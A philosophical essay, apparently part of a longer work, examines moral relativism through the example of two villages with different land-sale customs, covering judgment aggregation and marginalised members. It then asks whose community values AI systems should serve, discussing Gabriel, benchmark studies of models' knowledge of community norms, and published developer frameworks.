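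The comparison with weight is more promising, although Velleman doesn't take it this far. The Earth and the Moon both pull on a spacecraft between them, and the two pulls combine. In Birch, not having asked her brother weighs against selling, while in Alder nothing weighs against asking him. If the villages' pulls also combine, she should ask, and she needs no rule about which village comes first. But this assumes that the pulls of different communities can be measured on one scale. It also gives her a verdict that belongs to neither village, since few other people share her mixture of ties.

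How someone came to belong to a community may also matter. Crawford points out that people in Greenwich Village probably moved there because its values suited them, whereas a Kikuyu is born into the community. The woman was born into Alder and chose Birch. Someone could argue that Birch has the stronger claim on her because she chose it, or that Alder does because unchosen ties go deeper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which group is relevant is itself a morally significant question, and there is no objective way to tell where one group ends and the next begins.

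### Three elders and two answers

A village may lack a single view even when everyone knows who belongs to it. Suppose people in Alder leave disputes about land to three elders. The elders agree that an heir needs her siblings' consent to sell inherited land if, and only if, two things are true: such land belongs partly to the siblings, and nobody may sell shared land without the other owners' consent. They vote as follows.

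| | Inherited land belongs partly to the siblings | Partly owned land needs consent to sell | The heir needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First elder | yes | yes | yes |
| Second elder | yes | no | no |
| Third elder | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each elder's views are consistent, but the majority views are inconsistent because most elders accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. The heir may sell without asking if Alder's view is what most elders think about the sale, but not if it is what follows from the majority views about ownership and consent.

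*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a court with the same pattern of votes. Three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant's behaviour breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two premises and infer liability from the results. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Different majorities think that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three employees reject the sacrifice, because each disagrees with one of these premises.

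Replacing majority voting with another procedure does not solve the general problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence while also meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
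- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on what individuals think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

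Groups avoid the problem by giving something up. In Alder, the eldest of the three could make the final decision, which would violate anonymity. Or the elders could always settle the premises first and accept whatever follows, which would violate systematicity. They could also accept only what has overwhelming support. List and Pettit report that when there are three questions to decide, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. In a group of three that means unanimity, so Alder would have no view on any of the three questions.

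The villagers would not have to give up any of this if they thought sufficiently alike. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the conflict cannot arise. Velleman thinks communities do converge, so he might expect their members to line up this way. But people could easily agree to let heirs sell and still disagree about why, as the second and third elders do.

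If Alder has a custom for settling such conflicts, the relativist can appeal to it, but the villagers may be divided about the custom too. As List and Pettit point out, people often disagree about which propositions should be treated as premises. The elders could reason from shared ownership to a duty to get consent, while someone quite sure that heirs may sell could infer that the siblings don't own part of the land.

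This problem is worst for the endorsement reading, because "Alder's code allows the sale" may have no definite truth value until someone chooses a procedure. A relativist who regards morality as a practice could object that villages don't usually vote on morality, and that people in Alder do let heirs sell. That is a fair reply about the sale, but the problem can arise even when people don't vote on all the questions at once. List and Pettit also describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere.

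The same thing could happen in Alder. One year, the neighbours tell a sister to help pay for mending the wall around her brother's inherited field, because the field is partly hers. A few years later, they stop a man from selling a mill without his co-owner's consent. Then an heir sells a field without asking anyone, and nobody objects. The third reaction conflicts with the first two, and the practice alone doesn't show which to follow. This matters to the heir with the offer from the wind-turbine company. If she goes by the wall and the mill, she should probably consult her siblings, but if she goes by the earlier field sale, she needn't.

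### People nobody asks

The elders at least had one vote each, while other people in Alder had none. In 1938 the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir recalled his shock as a student at finding the words "Two Crows denies this" in a study of the Omaha people. Two Crows, an Omaha, had contradicted what an equally authoritative Omaha said about their customs. Sapir concluded that Two Crows wasn't wrong, and that anthropologists should start from what particular people think and do. Sodoma takes the story from Michele Moody-Adams, who argues that no society has only one view from the inside. People see their shared way of life differently depending on their age, sex, wealth and authority, and every society pushes some members, whom Moody-Adams calls "internal outsiders", to the margins.

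Some of these people are much easier to hear than others. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in the debate about whether liberal states should give minority cultures special rights. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) concerns cultures that endorse and facilitate men's control over women, for example at home, where men clearly have more power. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity*, she argued that supporters of group rights neglect private life, and feminists say they should pay more attention to differences within groups. Okin was writing about public policy rather than the meaning of "permissible", but her point applies to Alder, where selling land is largely a family matter. An ethnographer who talks to the heads of households may never hear from a younger sister before writing that Alder allows the sale.

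One response is to make sure that someone hears from her. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, discusses Okin's suggestion that younger women who have not been "co-opted" should be represented when groups negotiate over their rights, because older women may go along with the men. He thinks this smacks of "divide and rule". A relativist who adopted the suggestion would also have to decide which of Alder's women have been co-opted. That requires a way of telling which opinions are really their own, and we may be tempted to count the women who agree with us as independent.

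It also matters who is asking. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, objects that feminist critics of group autonomy fail to distinguish oppressed groups from others. He thinks that calling on the Israeli state to reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish marriages is very different from having a mostly Jewish legislature change Muslim family law. Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, adds that the men and women of a minority may both feel oppressed. A sister in Alder who resents the sales may therefore defend them to an official from the city, in which case her stated opinion is poor evidence of what she would say to her brothers.

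The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whom Sodoma discusses, worries that relativists may end up "siding with the abuser" if they treat a practice as acceptable to a community merely because people there follow it. Asking everyone in private would reduce this danger but not remove it, because, as Sonia Sikka points out, people may more or less agree about norms that developed while some of them were excluded from power. Sikka suggests that norms which really serve the interests of the powerful are ideology and should not count as moral. This test would protect the sisters, but a relativist who adopts it has to explain where it comes from. If it is not part of Alder's own mores, the relativist is judging those mores by an outside standard.

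The sisters' position differs across the three readings. On the endorsement reading, their opinions affect what is permissible only if those opinions count towards the code. The members' reading is about plain moral permission, so the sisters could have a good complaint even if everyone ignored it. On the perspectival reading, an eldest son who says "we allow it" is speaking about his sisters too. His statement is supposed to guide them because they belong to the same "us", even if they had no part in forming the way of life it expresses.

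### Whether a reformer has to be wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a dissident who challenges some of her society's fundamental standards is necessarily wrong. On the endorsement reading, the woman in Alder who says that heirs ought to ask may be right if the code includes consequences that most villagers reject. The first elder is in the same position, since he is outvoted on the sale even though each step of his argument has majority support.

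On the members' reading, the reformer isn't wrong just because she is outnumbered, though she might be wrong because of whatever explains the permission. If heirs may sell because everyone ought to follow local custom, she is mistaken as long as the custom lasts. If they may sell because of an agreement of Harman's kind, she may be right about what the agreement implies. Relativists hold that what is right for people is a function of their society's practices. Joseph Raz, whose work Sodoma draws on, points out that what is right can depend on those practices without being identical to them. This helps relativists, because a society's practices can then settle what is right even if its members haven't worked it out.

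The perspectival reading seems to leave the reformer less room to object. When she says that selling without asking is wrong, she means "wrong for us", and she is one of the people whose way of life permits it. She can't claim to be speaking only for herself. Velleman nevertheless thinks that people can have reasons to change their own way of life.

### Reasons the Kikuyu may have to change

Velleman first appeals to conflicts among local mores, which might give the Kikuyu reason to abolish female circumcision. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* doesn't name the mores that might count against the practice. But if, for example, Kikuyu parents are also expected to protect their daughters from avoidable pain and danger, then a mother would have a reason from within the Kikuyu way of life not to have her daughter cut.

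This allows a whole community to be mistaken about what it has reason to do. However, a conflict between two mores doesn't show which of them should change. If the practice violates the duty to protect daughters, the Kikuyu could abolish the practice or decide that the duty was never meant to cover it. The elders face a similar choice when their premises support a conclusion that most of them reject.

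Velleman can say more about whether people should keep or abandon a practice, since he thinks that everyone shares an aversion to pain and that some ways of life help people understand themselves better than others. A mother who winces at what is done to her daughter may find the practice harder to understand than its abolition. But it may also make sense to her as her daughter's entry into adult life, which she may expect to involve some pain. Whether she has more reason to keep the practice or abandon it then depends on how the rest of her way of life fits together, and not on the girl's pain alone.

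His requirement that a dissenter's justification must end in ordinary attitudes raises a similar problem, though many reformers can meet that requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there were arguments against slavery in the United States before the Civil War, and a relativist can say that Americans made progress by accepting the implications of values they already held. Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Sodoma quotes, found that people had known the arguments against duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery long before they gave up these practices. This suggests that local arguments against a bad practice are often available but may not be enough to end it.

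It can be unclear, though, whose feelings are ordinary. The younger sisters of Alder may all resent the sales and understand one another's resentment, while their brothers find it baffling. If the sisters form a community of their own, their complaint is justified there. But they also have to live with their brothers, and in the village as a whole the complaint may not be justified. Velleman says that attitudes must be ordinary for people in one's "social vicinity", but this doesn't settle whether the sisters' vicinity is their own group or the whole village.

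Velleman also gives a favourable account of why communities punish nonconformists. If everyone knows that exceptions are penalised, people will tend to converge on whatever they would prefer to be the rule, and he thinks they prefer rules that benefit everyone. This may work well while a rule is forming, but once Alder has its custom, the same penalties help to preserve it. A sister who protests alone is penalised as an exception, even if most of the others would join her if they could all protest at once. The argument also depends on people preferring the same rule, and brothers who sell and sisters who lose their homes probably don't.

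Finally, Velleman holds that reasoned change depends on where a community starts, because a change has to make sense to the people who make it. If Alder and Birch both reformed their land customs, Alder might come to expect heirs to share the price with their siblings, while Birch might let siblings give up their say in advance. Neither village would have to become more like the other. Velleman thinks that even if the whole world merged into one community, its way of life would still depend on the path that led there.

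This seems right about many reforms, and it explains why a custom that works in one village can't simply be copied in the next. But some changes are hard to describe as the next step from what people already believed. Sodoma takes an example from Philip Kitcher about old laws of retaliation, under which someone who killed another person's son could be punished by the death of their own son. Later laws punished only the killer. Kitcher's point is that the later laws replaced one idea of who should suffer for a crime with another, rather than extending an old protection to more people. Velleman could reply that parents under the old law already knew what it was like to resent being punished for something they hadn't done, and that reformers could start from that resentment.

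Velleman has less to offer where nothing of this kind is available. In *How We Get Along*, he admitted that his theory committed him to a more conservative attitude to conventional morality than he was used to. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* sets revolutionary change aside in a note, as a separate matter he discusses elsewhere. The hardest case is therefore an abolitionist in a society like the second one Harman imagined, where nothing in the shared understanding counts against slavery. She can refuse to own slaves, but on Velleman's account of justification she cannot justify her refusal to her neighbours.

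## Whose values a system should serve

More than a billion people use AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Many of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer people's questions. One model may answer questions from communities that disagree about what is permissible, so its developers have to decide whose values it should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates this question from the technical problem of getting a system to act on any values at all.

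Relativism, the view that what is permissible varies from one community to another, may seem to imply that a system should serve each community's own values, following Alder's morality in Alder and Birch's in Birch.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Selling without asking is permissible for Alder and not permissible for Birch.
2. Many other acts are like this, and no morality is valid for every community.
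3. So a system that works in a community ought to serve that community's values.

The first two steps aren't about AI systems, or about how anyone should treat a community they don't belong to. The conclusion follows only if we add that systems, or the people who build them, ought to conform to the morality of the community where the system works. Gabriel makes a related point about systems that learn values from data. Such a system might learn what people approve of from their behaviour, but someone would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from and whether those people are right.

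If the added norm binds developers everywhere, it is universal. Velleman denies that there are universal norms, so he would have to give up his relativism to accept it. On Harman's definition, a relativist can accept that some demands bind everyone. She could say that all developers ought to conform to local morality, and still deny that any deeper demand explains the difference between heirs in Alder and heirs in Birch. But she would have to explain why the demand to conform is universal when the demand to ask one's siblings is not, and her relativism doesn't help with that. The norm also resembles the rule that everyone should follow local custom, and has the same bad results where the custom is cruel.

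If the added norm is local, it belongs to the people who build the system or govern its use, since it is about what they should do. Engineers whose community thinks a good firm respects its customers' customs have a reason to build a system that follows Alder's morality in Alder. If their community instead believes in spreading its own morality, they have a reason to build a system that tells Alder's heirs to ask their siblings first. A relativist in Alder may resent this, but she can't object that relativism forbids it.

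A universalist can also accept that developers should respect local customs without accepting the relativist argument for it. She might think that people everywhere are entitled to run their own affairs, or that outsiders usually know too little about a village to correct it. These are good reasons, and they have limits that the relativist argument lacks. For instance, a village's right to run its own affairs is a weaker reason to help with a custom when some villagers had no say in it.

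### Tolerating and serving

People often infer tolerance from relativism, but relativism doesn't guarantee it. Someone in Birch might reason that selling without asking is permissible for Alder, so people in Birch should not interfere with sales there. That "should not" is itself a norm. Either it is universal, because everyone ought to leave other communities alone, or it comes from Birch's own mores and lasts only as long as Birch remains tolerant. If people in Birch came to think they ought to reproach such sellers wherever they live, relativism would imply that they have a reason to cross the stream and do so.

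Serving a community's values takes more than tolerating them. A notary in Birch who disapproves of a sale in Alder can tolerate it by staying out of it, but serving Alder's values would mean drawing up the deed. So even a sound argument for tolerance wouldn't settle whether a system should help. Staying out is also harder for a developer than for a notary. If a chatbot declines to discuss sales of family land, heirs in Alder can't get the help it gives them with everything else, and they may well take the refusal as criticism.

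Gabriel concedes more to relativism than he needs to. He writes that only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would let us accept every society's public conception of justice, or say that whoever governs a territory acquires the right to decide how AI is used there. But even a naive relativist doesn't have to accept that. If a government's treatment of dissidents were permissible for its own society, it still wouldn't follow that a foreign company should build the government a system for finding them.

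### What each reading would ask of a system

The three readings of "permissible for" suggest different instructions for a system. Relativists have not proposed these instructions, which are inferred from the readings.

On the endorsement reading, the natural instruction to give a system is to report what a community allows. The system would answer that people in Alder let heirs sell without asking and that people in Birch do not. To be accurate, it would also have to mention any objections among Alder's younger sisters and say that neither village has a view on wind turbines. A universalist could give a system the same instruction, because such reports are true or false whether or not relativism is correct. But an heir who reads the report may then ask the system to write a letter to a buyer. Developers can accept, as a fact about Alder, that its code allows the sale without knowing whether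 their system should write the letter.

The members' reading doesn't settle whether a language model may help an heir sell her field. Each member of Alder may sell without asking, but the model is not a member, and a permission doesn't always extend to helpers. A man may gamble away his own savings, for example, though it might be wrong of his financial adviser to help him. Of von Wright's grades of permission, only a claim obliges anyone to help the heir, as when the village orders the clerk to register her sale. It is hard to see how Alder could give such an order to a software company on another continent.

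On Harman's theory, moral demands bind only those who intend to act on them, or would if they thought clearly, so it is doubtful that a village's demands could bind an AI system at all. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu thinks that current language models can't do this, partly because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word. This reason is odd, since the three conditions are supposed to concern what a system can do, not how it does it. If current models nevertheless fail the conditions, what people call AI ethics is really the ethics of AI's designers, and any demand to serve Alder applies to the designers.

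On the perspectival reading, someone who says "that is permissible" without naming a community means "permissible for us". When a chatbot produces the same sentence, it is unclear whether "us" refers to the user and her neighbours, the company's staff, or the many people whose writing the model was trained on. It might be any of these. Velleman's test of regular interaction doesn't help, because a popular model interacts with people in both villages but is part of neither. Perhaps "us" refers to nobody, which would make the sentence false in the same way as the astronaut's remark about heavy rocks.

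Developers could avoid the problem by having the system name the community, as in "that is permissible in Alder". The system would then speak like an ethnographer, and on Velleman's theory an ethnographer's sentence doesn't guide anyone. This matters little for most readers in Alder, who can supply the "we" themselves. It matters more for the woman who grew up in Alder and lives in Birch, because she already knew what each village allows and wanted to know whose norms to follow.

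### A question from Alder about a sale in Birch

Suppose a woman in Alder asks a chatbot whether her friend in Birch did anything wrong by selling their late father's field without asking her brother. Telling the chatbot to serve each community's values doesn't settle what it should answer, because at least three communities are involved. The friend did nothing wrong by Alder's standards, but she did by Birch's. The chatbot's developers may live in a city where people think such a sale is fine as long as the brother gets half the price.

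The theories about whose standards count also conflict. An agent relativist would use Birch's standards, because the friend lives there. An assessor relativist would say the woman should judge the answer by Alder's standards. A speaker relativist would use the standards of whoever the chatbot speaks for, so we would need to know who that is.

The chatbot could avoid the choice by replying that people in Birch expect an heir to ask first, so the brother probably feels wronged, but that people in Alder would see nothing to complain about. This is a good answer if the woman wants to understand why her friend's brother has stopped speaking to her friend. If she wants to know whether to keep taking her friend's side, it gives her something to think about but leaves the judgment to her.

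Now suppose the field is not yet sold, and the woman asks the chatbot to write an advertisement for it. Describing the two villages is no longer enough, because the chatbot must either write the advertisement or decline. Writing it would serve the user's values to the detriment of a man in Birch who isn't using the system and whose village sides with him. Developers could have the chatbot help with any lawful sale. That policy would be clear and perhaps sensible, but it would come from the developers, not from either village's morality.

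### How well models know what communities endorse

To report what a community allows, a system needs accurate information about that community's norms. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on material from Reddit, a website where people run their own discussion forums and vote comments up or down. The test contains 12,149 items from 6,919 forums. For each item, the model receives a description of the forum's values and style, written by another model from some of the forum's most popular posts and comments. In one task, the model also receives a post and about four comments, and must pick the one the forum preferred.

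The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked correctly 40 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 39 per cent and Grok-4 at 37 per cent. Guessing would get about 25 per cent. The models did even worse at predicting how the forum's votes were spread. Lin and Wei compared the predicted order of the comments with the real one, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The best score was 0.17.

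Some models seemed much better at recognising which forum a set of votes came from. GPT-4o was right 84 per cent of the time, but it was mostly recognising the topic or the wording, since it kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text. Models were also less accurate about smaller forums. That matters for villages like Alder, whose people may have written very little that a model could learn from.

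All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but votes would still be a poor guide to what a community permits. People vote for comments that are funny or well put, and a forum's members can like one answer best while finding all four acceptable. Lin and Wei acknowledge that votes only stand in for collective preferences, and suggest adding records of what moderators removed and which rules a forum adopted. These records would be closer to a moral code. Even a model with a perfect score would only describe the forum's views, as an ethnographer might, and its developers would still have to decide whether it should give the answers the forum likes.

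*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines what models do when nobody tells them which community they are addressing. Van Nuenen gave four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum without saying where the posts came from. He then compared the models' advice with the comment that got the most votes, counting words and phrases to measure the differences. Two people also compared 50 pairs of answers by hand. When both saw a clear difference, they almost always agreed about which answer was more certain, more in favour of leaving, or more like therapy.

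The forum's advice was blunter than the models'. On an index of how strongly the advice favoured leaving the partner, the forum's top comments scored 0.58 and the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40. Commenters also gave people permission to leave, telling them that they could go or didn't have to stay. They used about five such phrases for every phrase that only expressed sympathy or told people what they deserved, while the models used about one for every four. The models' responses often mentioned the same warning signs as the comments, but they seldom gave anyone permission to act on them.

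The gap was widest on 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of the suitable comments used the language of leaving, many of them about controlling behaviour or infidelity. There the forum scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. Part of this gap arises because van Nuenen selected posts on which people recommended leaving, which was bound to raise the forum's score. The models' scores rose on these posts too, so their advice was not equally cautious in every situation. In a separate comparison without this selection problem, on 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, the models averaged 0.39, against 0.64 for the forum.

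These results don't show that the models' advice was worse. Forum members vote for advice that sounds certain, and they tend to assume that a person who leaves will have money and somewhere to go, so van Nuenen uses the forum as a baseline and not as a standard of good advice. His results do show that a model nobody has assigned to a community still has a characteristic way of giving advice, which can differ a good deal from that of the people asking. He suggests that safety training and the mix of texts that models learn from may be causes. When he asked the models to answer as forum members would, they hedged less and recommended leaving more often, but the difference in granting permission grew by 77 per cent.

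### Fair principles for people who disagree

If a model will inevitably advise people in one way or another, someone has to choose which. Gabriel's proposal for how to choose starts from moral disagreement, but it isn't relativist. He thinks it very unlikely that any moral theory we can now name contains the whole truth about morality. Even if we became confident in one, we probably couldn't persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, a point he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Developers who built the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for principles for AI that would be fair to choose while people still disagree.

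Rawls argued that the members of a society can support the same principles of justice for different religious or philosophical reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A system could come close to serving each community's own values by following whatever principles have this kind of support in the society where it works. Gabriel finds the idea appealing, and points out that people in the United States already criticise parole recommendation algorithms for departing from their legal system's own notions of fairness.

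He gives three reasons for wanting something broader. Some practices are oppressive even though a society widely supports them. Groups with decent moralities can conflict because their moralities differ. And AI may be hard to divide by territory. Governments have shaped the internet in their own countries, but its basic design still affects how everyone uses it.

To find broader principles, we could combine individual opinions by some voting procedure, which would raise the problem that Alder's three elders had. Or we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, might want humans to keep control of it, and might object to large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. In the valley, someone who didn't know whether she would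 be an eldest son or a younger sister might want a system to mention the siblings before it helped an heir to sell.

Gabriel openly assumes the missing premise, that people are free and equal and that nobody should simply impose their values on others. These are moral claims, and he applies them to everyone who lives with AI. A relativist could answer that they are valid only in liberal societies, but then Gabriel's argument would give a developer in a society that rejects them no reason to follow it.

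### Human rights and widely shared values

Gabriel also considers whether a global overlapping consensus already exists. The best candidate he discusses is the doctrine of human rights, which people have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) develop the proposal because they worry that research on AI fairness, most of which takes place in Western institutions, imposes Western values on the rest of the world without discussion.

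They reply to the relativist's objection that human rights are Western. Borrowing an idea from the political scientist Jack Donnelly, they say human rights have a "relative universality", because these rights protect values found in many cultures against threats that modern institutions pose everywhere. They admit that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own purposes. But anti-colonial movements have also used human rights to resist outside interference, and people from the global South helped build the institutions that enforce them.

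Wide support doesn't prove that human rights are valid for someone who rejects them. Velleman could accept everything Prabhakaran and colleagues say about that support and still conclude that human rights are, at most, a ubiquitous norm. Wide support matters more for Gabriel's aim, because a system that follows principles most people already accept imposes on fewer people.

The most widely accepted rights give a system the least guidance. As Gabriel explains, most people agree that nobody should suffer violence, but this does little to establish what a system should do instead. Rights to goods such as health care would provide more guidance but have less support. Human rights probably don't settle whether an heir must ask her siblings, unless the custom disadvantages only sisters, in which case it may be discrimination. Prabhakaran and colleagues regard respect for human rights as necessary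 but not sufficient for ethical AI, and allow developers to build on it for particular communities.

General principles for AI have the same weakness. Gabriel describes a review of 84 sets of such principles that found they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these words meant and how to apply them, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

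Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, want AI both to avoid harm and to help people live well. They suggest that organisations could rely on values that recur in many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, being able to form relationships, and taking part in a moral community. They acknowledge that some political and cultural traditions rank these values below stability or obedience, and that people who accept these values interpret them differently. They conclude that any attempt at alignment reflects some cultural point of view, and that developers have to make a moral choice where values are fundamentally opposed.

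They propose spreading the choice among many people. A company would supply a general model, and local groups, professional bodies or charities would adapt it to their own norms, much as volunteer moderators set the rules of a Reddit forum. People could switch from one version to another. This arrangement suits a chess club better than a village. If Alder's heads of household choose the village's version, a younger sister may have no practical way to leave it, and whoever designs the scheme has to decide whether she gets her own. Laukkonen and colleagues would favour giving her one, since they want any shared values to leave room for liberty and pluralism, but some communities do not share that preference.

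They contrast their proposal with Chinese law, which requires generative AI systems to conform to the core socialist values set by the Communist Party. Someone could describe this as serving local values too, which shows how easily "the community's values" can come to mean the values of whoever governs the community.

### Norms that a community practises

A developer who wants to respect Alder's norms also has to know which of the things people do there are norms. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to the common method of writing values as plain text and leaving a language model to interpret them. A sentence such as "be helpful" doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to anything else people value, and nothing in a list of such statements distinguishes a norm from a slogan or a passing fashion. They think a theory of values should restrict what can count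 as a norm without prescribing which norms people ought to have, as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence.

They mention several things that might distinguish a norm from other rules. The relevant community may practise or accept it, it may help people cooperate, or it may have come from a legitimate process. These criteria are better than counting votes or sales. If heirs in Alder sold without asking their siblings only because the registry office had lost the notification form, selling without asking would be a common practice but not a norm.

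However, these marks don't always occur together. Alder's permission to sell passes the test of practice. It may also help people cooperate, since heirs know that nobody will obstruct them and buyers know that a sale will stand. But no village meeting approved it and the younger sisters had no part in shaping it, so it may not have come from a legitimate process. Whether it did depends on the standard of legitimacy we use. By Alder's own standard, the permission may pass, because people there have always left such matters to the heads of families. If we instead require that everyone affected have a say, the developer is judging Alder from outside. A theory that includes a test of legitimacy therefore does more than describe a community's rules in the way a grammar describes a language.

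Edelman and colleagues also draw, surprisingly, on Velleman in their proposal for representing values across whole societies. They adopt his suggestion that people come to regard something, such as honesty, as a value when it proves good from many standpoints and in many situations. This suits their proposal because it explains how values can become stable without being universal. But a system can't use it to decide what to do about a question that two communities have settled differently, as Alder and Birch have.

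### What developers have published

Under all these proposals, someone still has to make the final choice. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) ask who may legitimately choose a system's values when it isn't practical for everyone to take part. They think full alignment is impossible, partly because whoever chooses may fail to represent somebody. They would accept some misalignment as long as the remaining risks are small, the developers can justify them, and people can revise the assessment later.

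The companies that build the models currently do much of the choosing, and two of them have published long accounts of how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to have good values, in the way that a person who is excellent at their job can also have good personal values. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes these as the values the company would like Claude to embody.

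*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, reports Anthropic's hope that people "across ethical traditions" will recognise Claude's conduct as sensible, open-minded and "culturally savvy". Anthropic cares less about Claude's ethical theories than about how Claude acts in particular situations, and thinks that Claude, like a human, can behave ethically without first settling the philosophical questions.

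Being culturally savvy means knowing what people in Alder expect and taking it into account. One can do that without adopting Alder's morality, as good doctors and diplomats do. Asking for the approval of people from many traditions also sets a standard that no single village could meet or change on its own. In this respect the passage is closer to an overlapping consensus than to serving each community's own values, though the consensus would be about Claude's character rather than a list of principles.

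OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* (2025) its formal framework for model behaviour. In the version of 27 October 2025, the company promises to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, for example because of local laws. This applies especially to changes that could affect people's fundamental human rights. OpenAI thus expects to make some local adjustments and treats human rights as a reason for particular care, but it promises to disclose such changes, not to refuse them.

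Both companies have also consulted the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how about a thousand people helped draft principles that Anthropic used to train an experimental model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their opinions differed from its policies. It rejected other suggestions, including some about political content tailored to the user, because it thought they were too risky. Such consultation gives more people influence over the developer's norm, but the developer still decides how to use their answers.

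The promise about local laws makes no difference for Alder and Birch, because state law doesn't settle whether an heir may sell without asking. The villages differ in their customs, and a model needs cultural knowledge to notice this. With that knowledge, it can tell the heir what her neighbours and her brother are likely to think. Alder's customs are only one consideration in whether the model should then help her sell, and her brother's loss may be another.
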